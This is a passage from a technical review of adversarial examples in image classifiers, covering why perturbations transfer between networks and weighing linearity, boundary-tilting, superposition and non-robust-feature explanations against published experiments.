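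To see why a perturbation is much more likely to make another network err than to make it give the same wrong label, they mapped the labels that all five networks gave on a plane through one photograph of an anemone fish. One axis was the gradient of VGG-16 and the other was a random direction. The regions that the networks classified correctly had closely matching boundaries. Just beyond the boundary, along the gradient, all three ResNets labelled the image "orange", but further out the networks disagreed. No network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 labels anywhere on the plane, so a one-step attack within it could not produce most target labels.

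Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular to one another, which may still be compatible with the high transfer rates. A photograph of the usual size has about 150,000 pixel values, and in that many dimensions two random directions are perpendicular to within a fraction of a degree. A small overlap between gradients may therefore be many times what chance would produce, and may be enough to fool another network if the perturbation is large.

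### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, asked how many separate directions lead from an image to an error, and how many of these two models share. Their method starts from the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the input. A step of ℓ2 length ε in direction $u$ raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\, u \cdot g$. Suppose that an error requires a rise of γ, and let $u_1, \dots, u_k$ be perpendicular directions of unit length that each achieve it. The squared components of $g$ along perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than its squared length, so

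$$k\left(\frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 \le \sum_{i=1}^{k} (u_i \cdot g)^2 \le \|g\|_2^2, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad k \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon \|g\|_2}{\gamma}\right)^2.$$

Tramèr and colleagues prove that this many directions, rounded down, always exist if the input has enough dimensions. For example, if a step along the gradient raises the loss by five times the required amount, one can find 25 perpendicular directions, each tilted slightly towards the gradient. The calculation treats the loss as linear, so they tested each direction on the actual models. They did not know γ in advance and kept the value that produced the most errors.

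In one experiment with two fully connected networks trained on MNIST and an ℓ2 budget of 5, an average of 44 directions fooled the surrogate, and about 25 of these also fooled the target. A random perturbation of length 5 from the space spanned by the directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89%. The vulnerable inputs therefore form a connected region with many dimensions, and the two models share much of it.

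The figure of 25 is specific to this pair of networks and this budget. For two convolutional networks, Tramèr and colleagues found 15 directions that worked on the surrogate, and only about two of them transferred. The bound also grows with the square of the budget, and a budget of 5 is large. Spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels, it changes each one by 0.18, about three times the change in Szegedy and colleagues' unstretched examples.

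They also compared decision boundaries directly. They moved away from each test image in a straight line and recorded where the predictions of a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network changed. They used three directions: towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest test image of another class, and towards a random input that the model put in another class. In most cases, the boundaries of two models were closer to each other than to the image. Towards the nearest image of another class, for example, the logistic regression's boundary was about 4 units from the image, and the other two models' boundaries were within 1 unit of that boundary. The main exception was the adversarial direction with the support vector machine as surrogate, where the gaps between boundaries were much larger.

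Overshooting the surrogate's boundary matters because the target's boundary can lie slightly farther away. In a comparison of two neural networks, the surrogate's boundary was on average 1.64 units away in the adversarial direction, and the target's was 0.32 units beyond it. When the target had undergone adversarial training, this gap grew to 0.63, but an attack still needed only about 2.3 units to cross both boundaries, well within its budget of 5. Researchers have proposed competing explanations for why separately trained models have such close boundaries, including shared non-robust features (patterns that predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse) and superposition (a network storing more features than it has dimensions).

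### When transfer fails

Tramèr and colleagues found evidence both for and against the hypothesis that any two accurate but fragile models for the same task share adversarial examples.

As evidence in favour, they made a perturbation without using any model. They subtracted the average MNIST 7 from the average 3 and shifted each test digit along the resulting direction, towards the other class, by an ℓ2 distance of 4. The digits remained easy to read, but accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic model (which can also use products of pairs of pixels) and from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network. A convolutional network's accuracy fell less, from 99.9% to 76%. The same method worked on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps for malware detection. Changing fewer than 10 of 1,000 yes-or-no features, on average, reduced accuracy from over 94% to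 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network.

Tramèr and colleagues altered images of 3s and 7s to show that adversarial examples do not always transfer. On the original images, more than 60% transferred between the linear and quadratic models. The researchers then gave two pixels in the centre of every image a positive or negative value, with opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. Neither pixel alone distinguishes the classes, so the linear model did not use them and continued to rely on the shape of the digit. The quadratic model could use the product of the two pixels, which identified the class perfectly.

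After both models were trained on these images, a standard gradient attack fooled the linear model, and flipping the sign of the central pixels fooled the quadratic one. Neither of these small changes fooled the other model. The example is artificial, but it disproves the general claim and shows that transfer depends on what the models have learned to use. An attacker who knew both models could still fool both by applying the two changes to one image.

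### Convolutional networks and transformers

Real models can also differ enough to weaken transfer. Mahmood and colleagues measured transfer between vision transformers, ordinary ResNets and the pretrained convolutional BiT models. For each pair, they took 1,000 images that both models classified correctly, ran FGSM, PGD and PGD with momentum on the surrogate, and kept the highest of the three transfer rates. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.031. Where surrogate and target are the same model, the surrogate was a separately trained copy.

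| Surrogate | Fooled ViT-L-16 | Fooled BiT-M-R101x3 | Fooled ResNet-164 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-16 (transformer) | 89.6% | 44.7% | 14.8% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 (pretrained convolutional) | 13.7% | 100.0% | 9.3% |
| ResNet-164 (convolutional) | 5.0% | 11.2% | 85.7% |

Transfer was strong within each family and mostly weak between families. The transformer's examples fooled the BiT model three times as often as the BiT model's examples fooled the transformer. The difference between convolution and self-attention can't alone explain the pattern, because the two convolutional models fooled each other about 10% of the time, less often than the transformer fooled either of them. These two models differed in size, pretraining and accuracy, and the experiment can't separate the effects of those differences.

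On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 0.062, the differences between families were smaller. Perturbations made for ViT-L-16 with 224-pixel input fooled ResNet-152 40.8% of the time, and those made for ResNet-152 fooled ViT-L-16 22.1% of the time. Perturbations also did not always transfer well within a family, since those made for either of the two BiT models fooled the other only 25% to 28% of the time.

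Because transfer is low, a system that holds a transformer and a BiT convolutional network, and picks one at random for each input, should survive many attacks made on either. Based on the ImageNet transfer rates, it should classify about 37% of attacked images correctly. Mahmood and colleagues then wrote an attack against both models together. At each step, the attack multiplies the transformer's gradient by a map of which parts of the image its self-attention draws on most, then adds the convolutional network's gradient. This attack succeeded 74.0% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 91.8% on ImageNet.

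So images that fool both models exist within the perturbation budget, but attacks on a single model rarely produce them. The defence did help against attackers without access to the models. It kept 57% accuracy, 26 percentage points more than a single model, against an attacker who had all of the CIFAR-10 training data and trained a surrogate on the system's outputs.

### Hand-made features

All the networks above learn features from pixels. Older vision systems often relied on features designed by people, such as the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG). HOG divides an image into small cells and records the strength of the edges in each cell along a few directions. The classifier receives only these summaries, which might filter out a faint adversarial pattern.

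Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, made perturbations for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 images and tested them on a nearest-neighbour classifier, a decision tree, two support vector machines and a small neural network, all using HOG features. With FGSM at 4/255, the four classical models lost between 16.6% and 59.1% of their original accuracy, depending on the model and the HOG settings. AlexNet, an older convolutional network, lost 14.4% of its accuracy to the same attack. Hsain and colleagues conclude that HOG gives no protection and that the classical models' losses match or exceed those seen when perturbations transfer between neural networks.

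The design of the experiment does not support so strong a conclusion. By their own description, Hsain and colleagues attacked the training images and fitted each classifier to the clean versions of those images before scoring it. They had also measured clean accuracy by cross-validation, which tests a model on images held back from training. For one HOG setting, the results can be put side by side:

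| Classifier on HOG features | Clean, held-back images | Clean, training images | Training images after FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% |
| Linear support vector machine | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% |
| RBF support vector machine | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% |

The RBF machine's accuracy fell by more than half under attack, but only to about its level on clean images it had never seen. The nearest-neighbour classifier did better on attacked training images than on new clean ones. Much of the accuracy they lost may therefore have come from memorising the training images. An unchanged training image is its own nearest neighbour, and any change to it might reduce accuracy by a similar amount. Random noise of the same size would have tested this, but Hsain and colleagues do not report trying it.

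The linear machine is the best evidence for the study's claim. It had memorised almost nothing, yet its accuracy fell from 42.0% to 27.4%. Some of the perturbation therefore probably survives the HOG step. Without a noise control, however, even this drop doesn't show that the adversarial direction caused it. The study also used only one surrogate and did not repeat its runs with different random seeds.

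In Hsain and colleagues' experiments, FGSM did more damage than PGD in all 32 combinations of classical model and HOG setting. FGSM also did more damage to AlexNet, reducing its accuracy to about 77%, compared with about 83% for PGD. This contradicts their view that the reversal is peculiar to transfer from networks to classical models. Earlier work on networks is also evidence against that view. Liu and colleagues' one-step gradient attack transferred about as well as their 100-step optimiser, and *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that the adversarial examples hardest to resist through adversarial training were also the least likely to transfer. Many-step attacks probably fit their perturbations to details of the surrogate that other models lack.

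### Adversarially trained surrogates

An adversarially trained model is harder to attack directly, but it can make a better surrogate. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 ImageNet architectures with a low-compute form of adversarial training and compared them with standard versions. Their transfer test used 2,000 images, four small surrogates and eight larger targets, with both versions of each model. Their attack, momentum integrated gradient, resembles PGD, but at each step it adds up gradients over a series of darkened copies of the image. The perturbation limit was 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so lower figures mean stronger transfer. The clean accuracies are averages over the eight targets.

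| Surrogates | Standard targets (clean: 78.3%) | Adversarially trained targets (clean: 64.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Awad and colleagues emphasise the contrast between 13.16% and 32.88%, but the two figures come from different targets as well as different surrogates, so comparisons within a column are safer. Perturbations made on adversarially trained surrogates did more damage to both groups of targets, and the difference was much greater for targets that were also adversarially trained.

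They also argue that such attacks hurt adversarially trained targets more than standard ones, because accuracy fell to 13.16% for the adversarially trained targets and 26.58% for the standard ones. But the adversarially trained targets started 14 points lower, and both groups lost almost the same amount, 51 and 52 points. The claim does hold if the loss is measured as a share of clean accuracy, since the adversarially trained targets kept about 20% of theirs and the standard ones 34%.

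The large attack budget limits what we can conclude about security from these results. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16/255, which is four times the usual ImageNet budget and eight times the 2/255 used to train the targets. A white-box PGD attack at 5/255 had already reduced the accuracy of these eight targets to between 6% and 13%, so the defence was failing well below the budget of the transfer attack. Awad and colleagues did not repeat the matrix at a budget the targets were trained for. The budget alone does not explain the results, though, because perturbations of the same budget from standard surrogates lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained targets by only 16 points.

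Transfer still depended on architecture. When both models had undergone adversarial training, convolutional surrogates reduced convolutional targets to 9.0% accuracy on average, but the one transformer target only to 19.3%. An attacker who knows the target's family may do better with a standard surrogate. A standard DenseNet121 reduced a standard DenseNet201 to 8.45%, while an adversarially trained DenseNet121 reduced it to 11.95%. Standard surrogates were also more effective within the EfficientNet and transformer families.

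In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) had already found that training a surrogate to resist very small perturbations makes its adversarial examples transfer better. Their result covers targeted attacks, which hardly transferred between Liu and colleagues' networks, and it holds between convolutional networks and transformers. The surrogates in Awad and colleagues' 2025 matrix are also only slightly robust, since they were all trained with half the usual budget. Because the budget never varied, the matrix doesn't show whether stronger adversarial training would make a surrogate's examples transfer better or worse.

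## Does the cause lie in how classifiers compute?

Separately trained classifiers often misclassify the same altered inputs, which suggests that they share a weakness. In one group of explanations, this weakness comes from how a classifier turns an input into scores. The oldest explanation is that the scores are nearly linear in the input, a rival is that the decision boundaries are badly angled, and the newest is that networks pack many features into few dimensions.

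### The linearity account

In the paper that introduced FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. A network is non-linear overall, but components such as ReLU units respond linearly over wide ranges, which makes the network easier to train. Near a given image, the network's score may therefore be close to linear, behaving much like $w \cdot x$, a weighted sum of the pixel values.

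For such a score, an FGSM step is the worst possible change η within an ℓ∞ budget, and it shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} w \cdot \eta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

Suppose a classifier gives each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can shift the score by about 0.0003 per value, or about 0.96 in total. If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the total shift has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times 8/255$, or about 0.017.

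The attack is therefore about 55 times as strong as typical random noise of the same size. This ratio is the square root of the number of input values, so it is 28 for an MNIST digit and nearly 390 for a photograph with 150,000 values.

The account explains why heavy random noise does little damage. It also predicts that one gradient step should be enough to fool a network, which fits FGSM's success on MNIST. It also explains why adversarial examples transfer, at least between linear models, because models trained for the same task learn similar weights.

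Other results fit the linearity explanation badly. The large BiT model in Mahmood and colleagues' study withstood most one-step attacks on CIFAR-10 but no multi-step ones, so its loss can't be close to linear across the whole range of allowed perturbations. The scores of tree ensembles are flat almost everywhere, yet tree ensembles were the easiest classifiers to fool in Kantchelian and colleagues' comparison.

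The account also leaves out the effect of training. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 can have the same ReLU units as a standard one and still be much harder to fool. In the formula, this difference appears as a smaller sum of absolute gradients, but the formula does not explain why standard training leaves that sum large.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, wrote that the formal argument that linearity causes adversarial examples is unconvincing. They added that linear models are not vulnerable on every class of images, and that the adversarial 3s and 7s that fool logistic regression look very different from the adversarial photographs that fool GoogLeNet.

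A linear model need not be vulnerable, because a shift of 0.96 changes its decision only if the score starts within that distance of the boundary. Suppose that two classes of images differ by 0.5 at every pixel value, always in the direction of the weight's sign. Their scores are then about 15.4 apart. If the boundary is halfway between them, an attacker must shift the score by 7.7 to reach it, which is eight times what the budget allows. If the classes differ by only 0.02 at each value, with the same weights and number of pixels, the boundary is 0.31 away and the attack crosses it easily.

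Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that real images fill only a small part of the input space. They model each class's images as lying on a surface with far fewer dimensions than that space. The decision boundary must separate the classes on that surface, but its angle to the surface hardly affects accuracy. A boundary that lies almost flat against the surface still separates the images correctly, but it passes very close to all of them.

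Two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Put one class at $(-1, 0)$ and the other at $(1, 0)$, so that the data vary only along the first axis, and classify by the sign of $x_1 + kx_2$. Every value of $k$ gives perfect accuracy, but the margin is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}.$$

When $k = 0$, the boundary is vertical and the margin is 1. Raising $k$ to 10 tilts the boundary and reduces the margin to about 0.1. The shortest path across the boundary then runs almost entirely along the second axis, where the data do not vary.

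Overfitting may tilt a classifier's boundary. If the second coordinate varies slightly in the training sample and happens to correlate with the class, a large $k$ helps to fit that sample. Regularisation discourages a large $k$ by penalising large weights. Tanay and Griffin found that very strong regularisation minimises the tilt and makes the classifier close to a nearest-centroid classifier, which picks the class whose average image is closest. Very weak regularisation lets the boundary tilt and produces strong adversarial examples.

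If tilting is the cause, regularisation should make linear classifiers harder to fool. In the PDF experiment, Biggio and colleagues varied the regularisation setting of their linear support vector machine, and it made no difference to how easily the classifier was fooled. This is only weak evidence against tilting, because the attacker could add keywords but not remove them.

Transfer is a harder problem for the overfitting explanation. If boundaries tilt to fit chance features of the training sample, two networks trained on separate samples should tilt in different directions. Yet many of Szegedy and colleagues' enlarged perturbations transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the data. This difficulty would not arise if boundaries tilted along directions in which the whole population of images, and not just one sample, varies little.

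*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt along such low-variance directions. It reports that a network's adversarial examples lie closer to the surface of real images after training against stronger attacks, as the conjecture predicts.

*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports a different hypothesis that also attributes the vulnerability to training. Once a network classifies a training image correctly, that image has little further influence on the decision boundary, so the boundary may stop moving while it is still close to the image.

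### Why linear classifiers share adversarial directions

*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) proved that all linear classifiers that correctly separate the same training data share an adversarial direction, however they were trained, so some transfer between them is certain.

The proof uses the support vector machine that separates the data with the widest possible margin. Let the examples be $x_i$ with labels $y_i = \pm 1$. A standard result gives this machine's weight vector as $w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$, where no $\alpha_i$ is negative and $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$. Now take any other linear classifier, with weights $w$ and constant $b$, that gets every example right by a score of at least γ. Then

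$$w \cdot w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i (w \cdot x_i) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i (w \cdot x_i + b) \ge \gamma \sum_i \alpha_i > 0.$$

The second step adds $b$ without changing the value because the $\alpha_i y_i$ sum to zero. Since $w \cdot w^*$ is positive, moving an example with label $y$ in the direction $-y w^*$ steadily lowers the score for its correct class, and the classifier's prediction eventually changes.

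A step just longer than the widest possible margin makes every separating classifier misclassify at least one training example, but that step is long if the classes are far apart. Charles and colleagues put no limit on the size of the change, and a long enough step towards the other class may change what the image shows. The theorem therefore explains why classifiers share a direction, but not why a tiny step along it should cause errors.

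A second theorem covers classifiers trained on separate samples of $n$ examples. Suppose that each classifier is confidently right on all but a share ρ of its own sample. With probability at least $1 - 4/n^2$, a single direction is adversarial for both classifiers on at least

$$(1-2\rho)n - 2BR\sqrt{n} - 4\sqrt{n \ln n}$$

examples from each sample, where $B$ and $R$ are upper limits on the lengths of the weight vectors and the inputs. For $n = 10{,}000$, ρ = 0.05 and $BR = 10$, the guarantee covers about 5,800 examples in each sample.

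Charles and colleagues also proved a version for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no negative weights in the output layer. In these networks, the inputs classified as −1 form a convex region, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Given one training example from each class, every input in this region will leave it if moved far enough in the direction from the −1 example to the +1 example. If some input could be moved forever in that direction without leaving, then because the region is convex, the −1 example could be too, yet it would reach the +1 example, which lies outside the region. But the direction is simply the difference between two images of different classes, and the restriction on the output weights rules out most practical networks.

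This direction also works against linear classifiers, but the support vector machine's direction may not work against ReLU networks. Charles and colleagues found the same asymmetry on MNIST with 50 linear support vector machines and 50 ordinary neural networks, each trained on 10,000 random digits. Multi-step attacks made on the networks fooled the support vector machines much more often than random changes did. Attacks made on the support vector machines fooled other support vector machines but did little better than random changes against the networks. If the networks behaved like linear models with similar weights, these attacks should have fooled them too.

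### Superposition and interference

A deep network is too complex to describe as a weighted sum of pixel values. Researchers who study networks' internal workings apply similar arithmetic to features, the properties a network detects in an input. A common view is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations (the outputs of its units).

A layer with $d$ units has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than $d$ features if their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. This works reasonably well because most features are absent from any one image. Superposition is also common; ResNet-18, for example, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from a layer of 512 units.

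The cost is interference between features. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, describe it with a readout formula. Let $v_i$ be the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, and $a_i$ its strength in the current image, so that the layer's activations are $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. Reading off feature $j$ gives

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

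The first term is the feature's true strength. The sum is interference from the other features, and it is zero only if the directions are perpendicular or the contributions happen to cancel.

Suppose feature $j$ has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 99 other features. An ordinary image that contains two of them at strength 1 raises the readout by 0.2, and the network can learn to subtract a constant that cancels this. An attacker who adds 0.05 to the strength of each of the 99 raises the readout by 0.495, far more than the constant cancels. The arithmetic is the same as in the linearity account, with overlaps in place of weights. Stevinson and colleagues therefore present superposition as refining that account by specifying which directions are sensitive.

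Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, add that the errors can accumulate, because false activations in one layer become inputs to the next, where the attacker can exploit overlaps again. They also suggest that adversarial patterns look like noise because the attack activates many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

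### Testing superposition on an artificial task

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network, so Stevinson and colleagues designed a task in which they knew them all. Each input consists of $K$ blocks of numbers between 0 and 1, many of them zero, and the correct class is the block with the largest sum. A two-layer linear network compresses the input into $m$ numbers, then computes the $K$ scores. If $m$ is smaller than $K$, the class directions have to overlap. The researchers could also recompute the true class after every attack, which is impossible with photographs, so they counted only attacks that left the true class unchanged.

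Let $W_e$ be the matrix that compresses the input and $w_c$ the direction from which the network reads class $c$. A perturbation δ changes the gap between the scores of a wrong class $t$ and the correct class $s$ by $(w_t - w_s) \cdot W_e \delta$. For a fixed ℓ2 length, this is largest when

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s).$$

The best attack therefore alters the inputs of unrelated classes as well, in proportion to their overlap with $w_t - w_s$.

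PGD found perturbations close to this prediction. Their cosine similarity to the predicted direction (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored about zero. However, the predicted direction in a linear network is the gradient of the gap between the two scores, and PGD follows gradients, so close agreement was likely whether or not features overlapped. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reached 0.55 with 90 classes.

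The experiments that changed the amount of superposition are more convincing. When $m$ equalled $K$, the network learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts at each perturbation size produced no adversarial examples. Every change that altered the network's answer also altered the true class. As the classes became more crowded, robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 fell sharply:

| Size of the compressed layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
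|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes also rises along each row, but it can't be the main reason for the decline, because robust accuracy was 31.0% with six classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five. A task with more classes may still be harder to do robustly.

### Superposition and transfer

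The artificial task also led to the prediction that attacks will transfer between two networks if one network's directions are a rotated copy of the other's. Optimal attacks depend only on the overlaps between directions, and rotation doesn't change those overlaps, so the same attacks are best against both networks.

Stevinson and colleagues varied how similarly networks arranged their features by changing which inputs tended to be active together. With independent inputs, networks that started from different random weights arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. Linking the classes in pairs raised transfer to 33%. When neighbouring classes around a circle tended to occur together, nearly all networks learned the same arrangement, and transfer reached 98%.

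The 5% figure doesn't contradict Charles and colleagues' theorem, even though these networks are also linear classifiers trained on similar data. The theorem guarantees only that some shared direction exists. It doesn't limit how far an input must move along that direction, or guarantee that an attack made on one model will use it.

Superposition can thus explain both strong and weak transfer, an advantage over the simple linearity account. It might explain why perturbations rarely transferred between the transformer and the convolutional networks that Mahmood and colleagues studied, but they did not measure how the networks' features were arranged.

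### Superposition in image classifiers

To test the idea on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer inserted just before the final scores. For each successful attack, they measured how much the change in pixels raised or lowered each class's score. They compared this with the overlaps in the final layer, leaving out the original class and the class the network switched to. In one attack that changed the network's classification from truck to car, the perturbation also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse".

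The results for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 2/255, were as follows:

| Width of the narrow layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation with predicted pattern | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

When classes overlapped heavily, the overlaps predicted the pattern of the attack well. The trend also held for a ResNet-50, whose clean accuracy stayed above 94% at every width, so the transformer's poor accuracy with a narrow layer did not cause the trend.

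The last column is evidence against superposition as the main cause of vulnerability in these networks. Widening the layer from 2 to 10 removed about four fifths of the overlap, yet the network was almost as easy to fool. Under attack, it kept about 15% of its clean accuracy with the widest layer, compared with 20% with the narrowest. Stevinson and colleagues cite the same figures to show that vulnerability isn't simply a lack of capacity, because accuracy on blurred and noisy images fell with clean accuracy as the layer narrowed, while accuracy under attack hardly changed. The two readings are compatible. Superposition in earlier layers could still be responsible, because these measurements cover only the last layer.

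Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a form of regularisation that penalises large weights, in transformers without a narrow layer. The number of dimensions needed to describe most of the variation in the final representation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between attacks and overlaps rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They warn that standard regularisation may create vulnerabilities, whereas Tanay and Griffin's work on boundary tilting led them to expect that it would reduce them. The higher correlation shows that attacks followed the overlaps more closely, but not that the networks became easier to fool.

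Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. The results on the artificial task support the claim that it is sufficient. Simpler classifiers confirm that it is not necessary, because attackers can fool a decision tree or a linear classifier that works directly on pixels, and neither has a hidden layer in which features could overlap.

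### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

If overlapping features cause vulnerability, a network that becomes robust might be expected to reduce the overlap. Gorton and Lewis tested this, and also the reverse, in a toy model that Elhage and colleagues devised in 2022. The model compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

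A feature the model represents has a column of $W$ of length about 1, and a feature it ignores has a column close to zero. Dividing the sum of the squared weights by 20, the number of dimensions, therefore gives the number of features per dimension. The model has no classes, so an attack succeeds to the extent that it worsens the reconstruction. The attacker could change the input by 10% of its average length.

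Gorton and Lewis first varied superposition by changing how often each feature was present, because a model can pack rare features more tightly. Across 30 models, vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension, with one marked dip where models arranged features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. They then trained the models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. These models had fewer features per dimension than the standard models, and about half the average interference between features.

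However, the amount of superposition did not fully predict robustness. Adversarially trained models were often more robust than standard models with the same number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis suspect that how the features are arranged matters too, which would also explain the dip.

On ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether changing robustness changes superposition, and not the reverse, because there is no known way to set the level of superposition in a real network. They took versions adversarially trained on ImageNet at several ℓ2 budgets and fitted a sparse autoencoder to each, which is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of features. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, since they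 could think of no other cause. But adversarial training may make a network's activations less varied, and so easier to rebuild whether or not features overlap.

They also found that PGD raised the average number of active dictionary entries in ResNet18's last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks exploit interference between many features. FGSM raised it only to 128.

Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is a cause of adversarial vulnerability and may be the main one. They also argue that it could explain why networks trained on mislabelled adversarial images classify clean images correctly, a result that others attribute to features in the data.

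Their results leave open whether adversarial training works by reducing superposition or reduces it as a side effect. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, argues that adversarial training makes a model drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to represent. He used the same toy model but made 30 features strong and 70 weak, with the weak ones standing in for non-robust features. At all four sparsity levels he tested, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features. Standard training dropped none of them at two of those levels.

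The design made this outcome likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, so a typical error in one of them could add 900 times as much to the squared loss. The attack's size was a fixed share of the whole input's length, which depends almost entirely on the strong features, so even a modest attack could be much larger than the weak ones. Elimadi also chose sparsity levels at which adversarially trained models were known to drop more features than standard ones. The experiment shows that the mechanism is possible, but it remains untested in image classifiers.

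Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found a different pattern. They also fitted sparse autoencoders, but instead of the reconstruction error they measured how evenly the activation is spread over the dictionary. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activation, the effective number of features is

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

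Four equally active features give $F = 4$. If one of them accounts for 70% of the activation and the other three for 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6. Dividing $F$ by the number of units gives the measure of superposition. A value above 1 indicates that features must share dimensions. In toy models where the true value was known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

Bereska and colleagues applied this measure to several kinds of network, including ResNet-18, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adversarial training reduced the effective number of features when the task was complex or the network small. When the task was simple and the network had spare capacity, adversarial training increased the number while still making the network more robust. They conclude that this contradicts the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability.

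This result contradicts the prediction that robustness always requires fewer features, and it counts against Elimadi's mechanism, at least as a general rule. It is weaker evidence against interference as a cause, because $F$ counts features without measuring the angles between them. A network could therefore gain features and still arrange them in a way that makes attacks harder. A network with spare capacity could also add features without any overlap.

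*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, attributes part of the disagreement to different stand-ins for the number of features. It also notes that the strongest control in Stevinson and colleagues' work removed overlap by widening the network, which also gave it more capacity. A more decisive experiment would reduce the overlap in a trained network of fixed size and test whether robust accuracy rises without a loss of clean accuracy. According to the survey, it is still unknown whether this is possible.

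## Does the cause lie in the features the data offer?

A classifier may be fragile because of the patterns it learns from its training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that image collections contain patterns that predict the class well but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so a network uses these patterns as readily as it uses features such as ears or tails. Separately trained networks learn many of the same patterns, which would explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools others.

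### Useful, robust and non-robust features

For two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

It is robust if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation of every input:

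$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0,$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted perturbations. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but an attacker can make its correlation with the label negative.

For example, suppose a faint pattern raises or lowers each of an image's 3,072 values by 0.01 in one class, and the other class has the reverse pattern. Each value also varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.2, which hides the pattern. Averaged over the whole image, the pattern still identifies the class 99.7% of the time. But an attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, can shift every value by three times the pattern's strength, which is enough to reverse the pattern. A pattern ten times as strong would survive the same attack.

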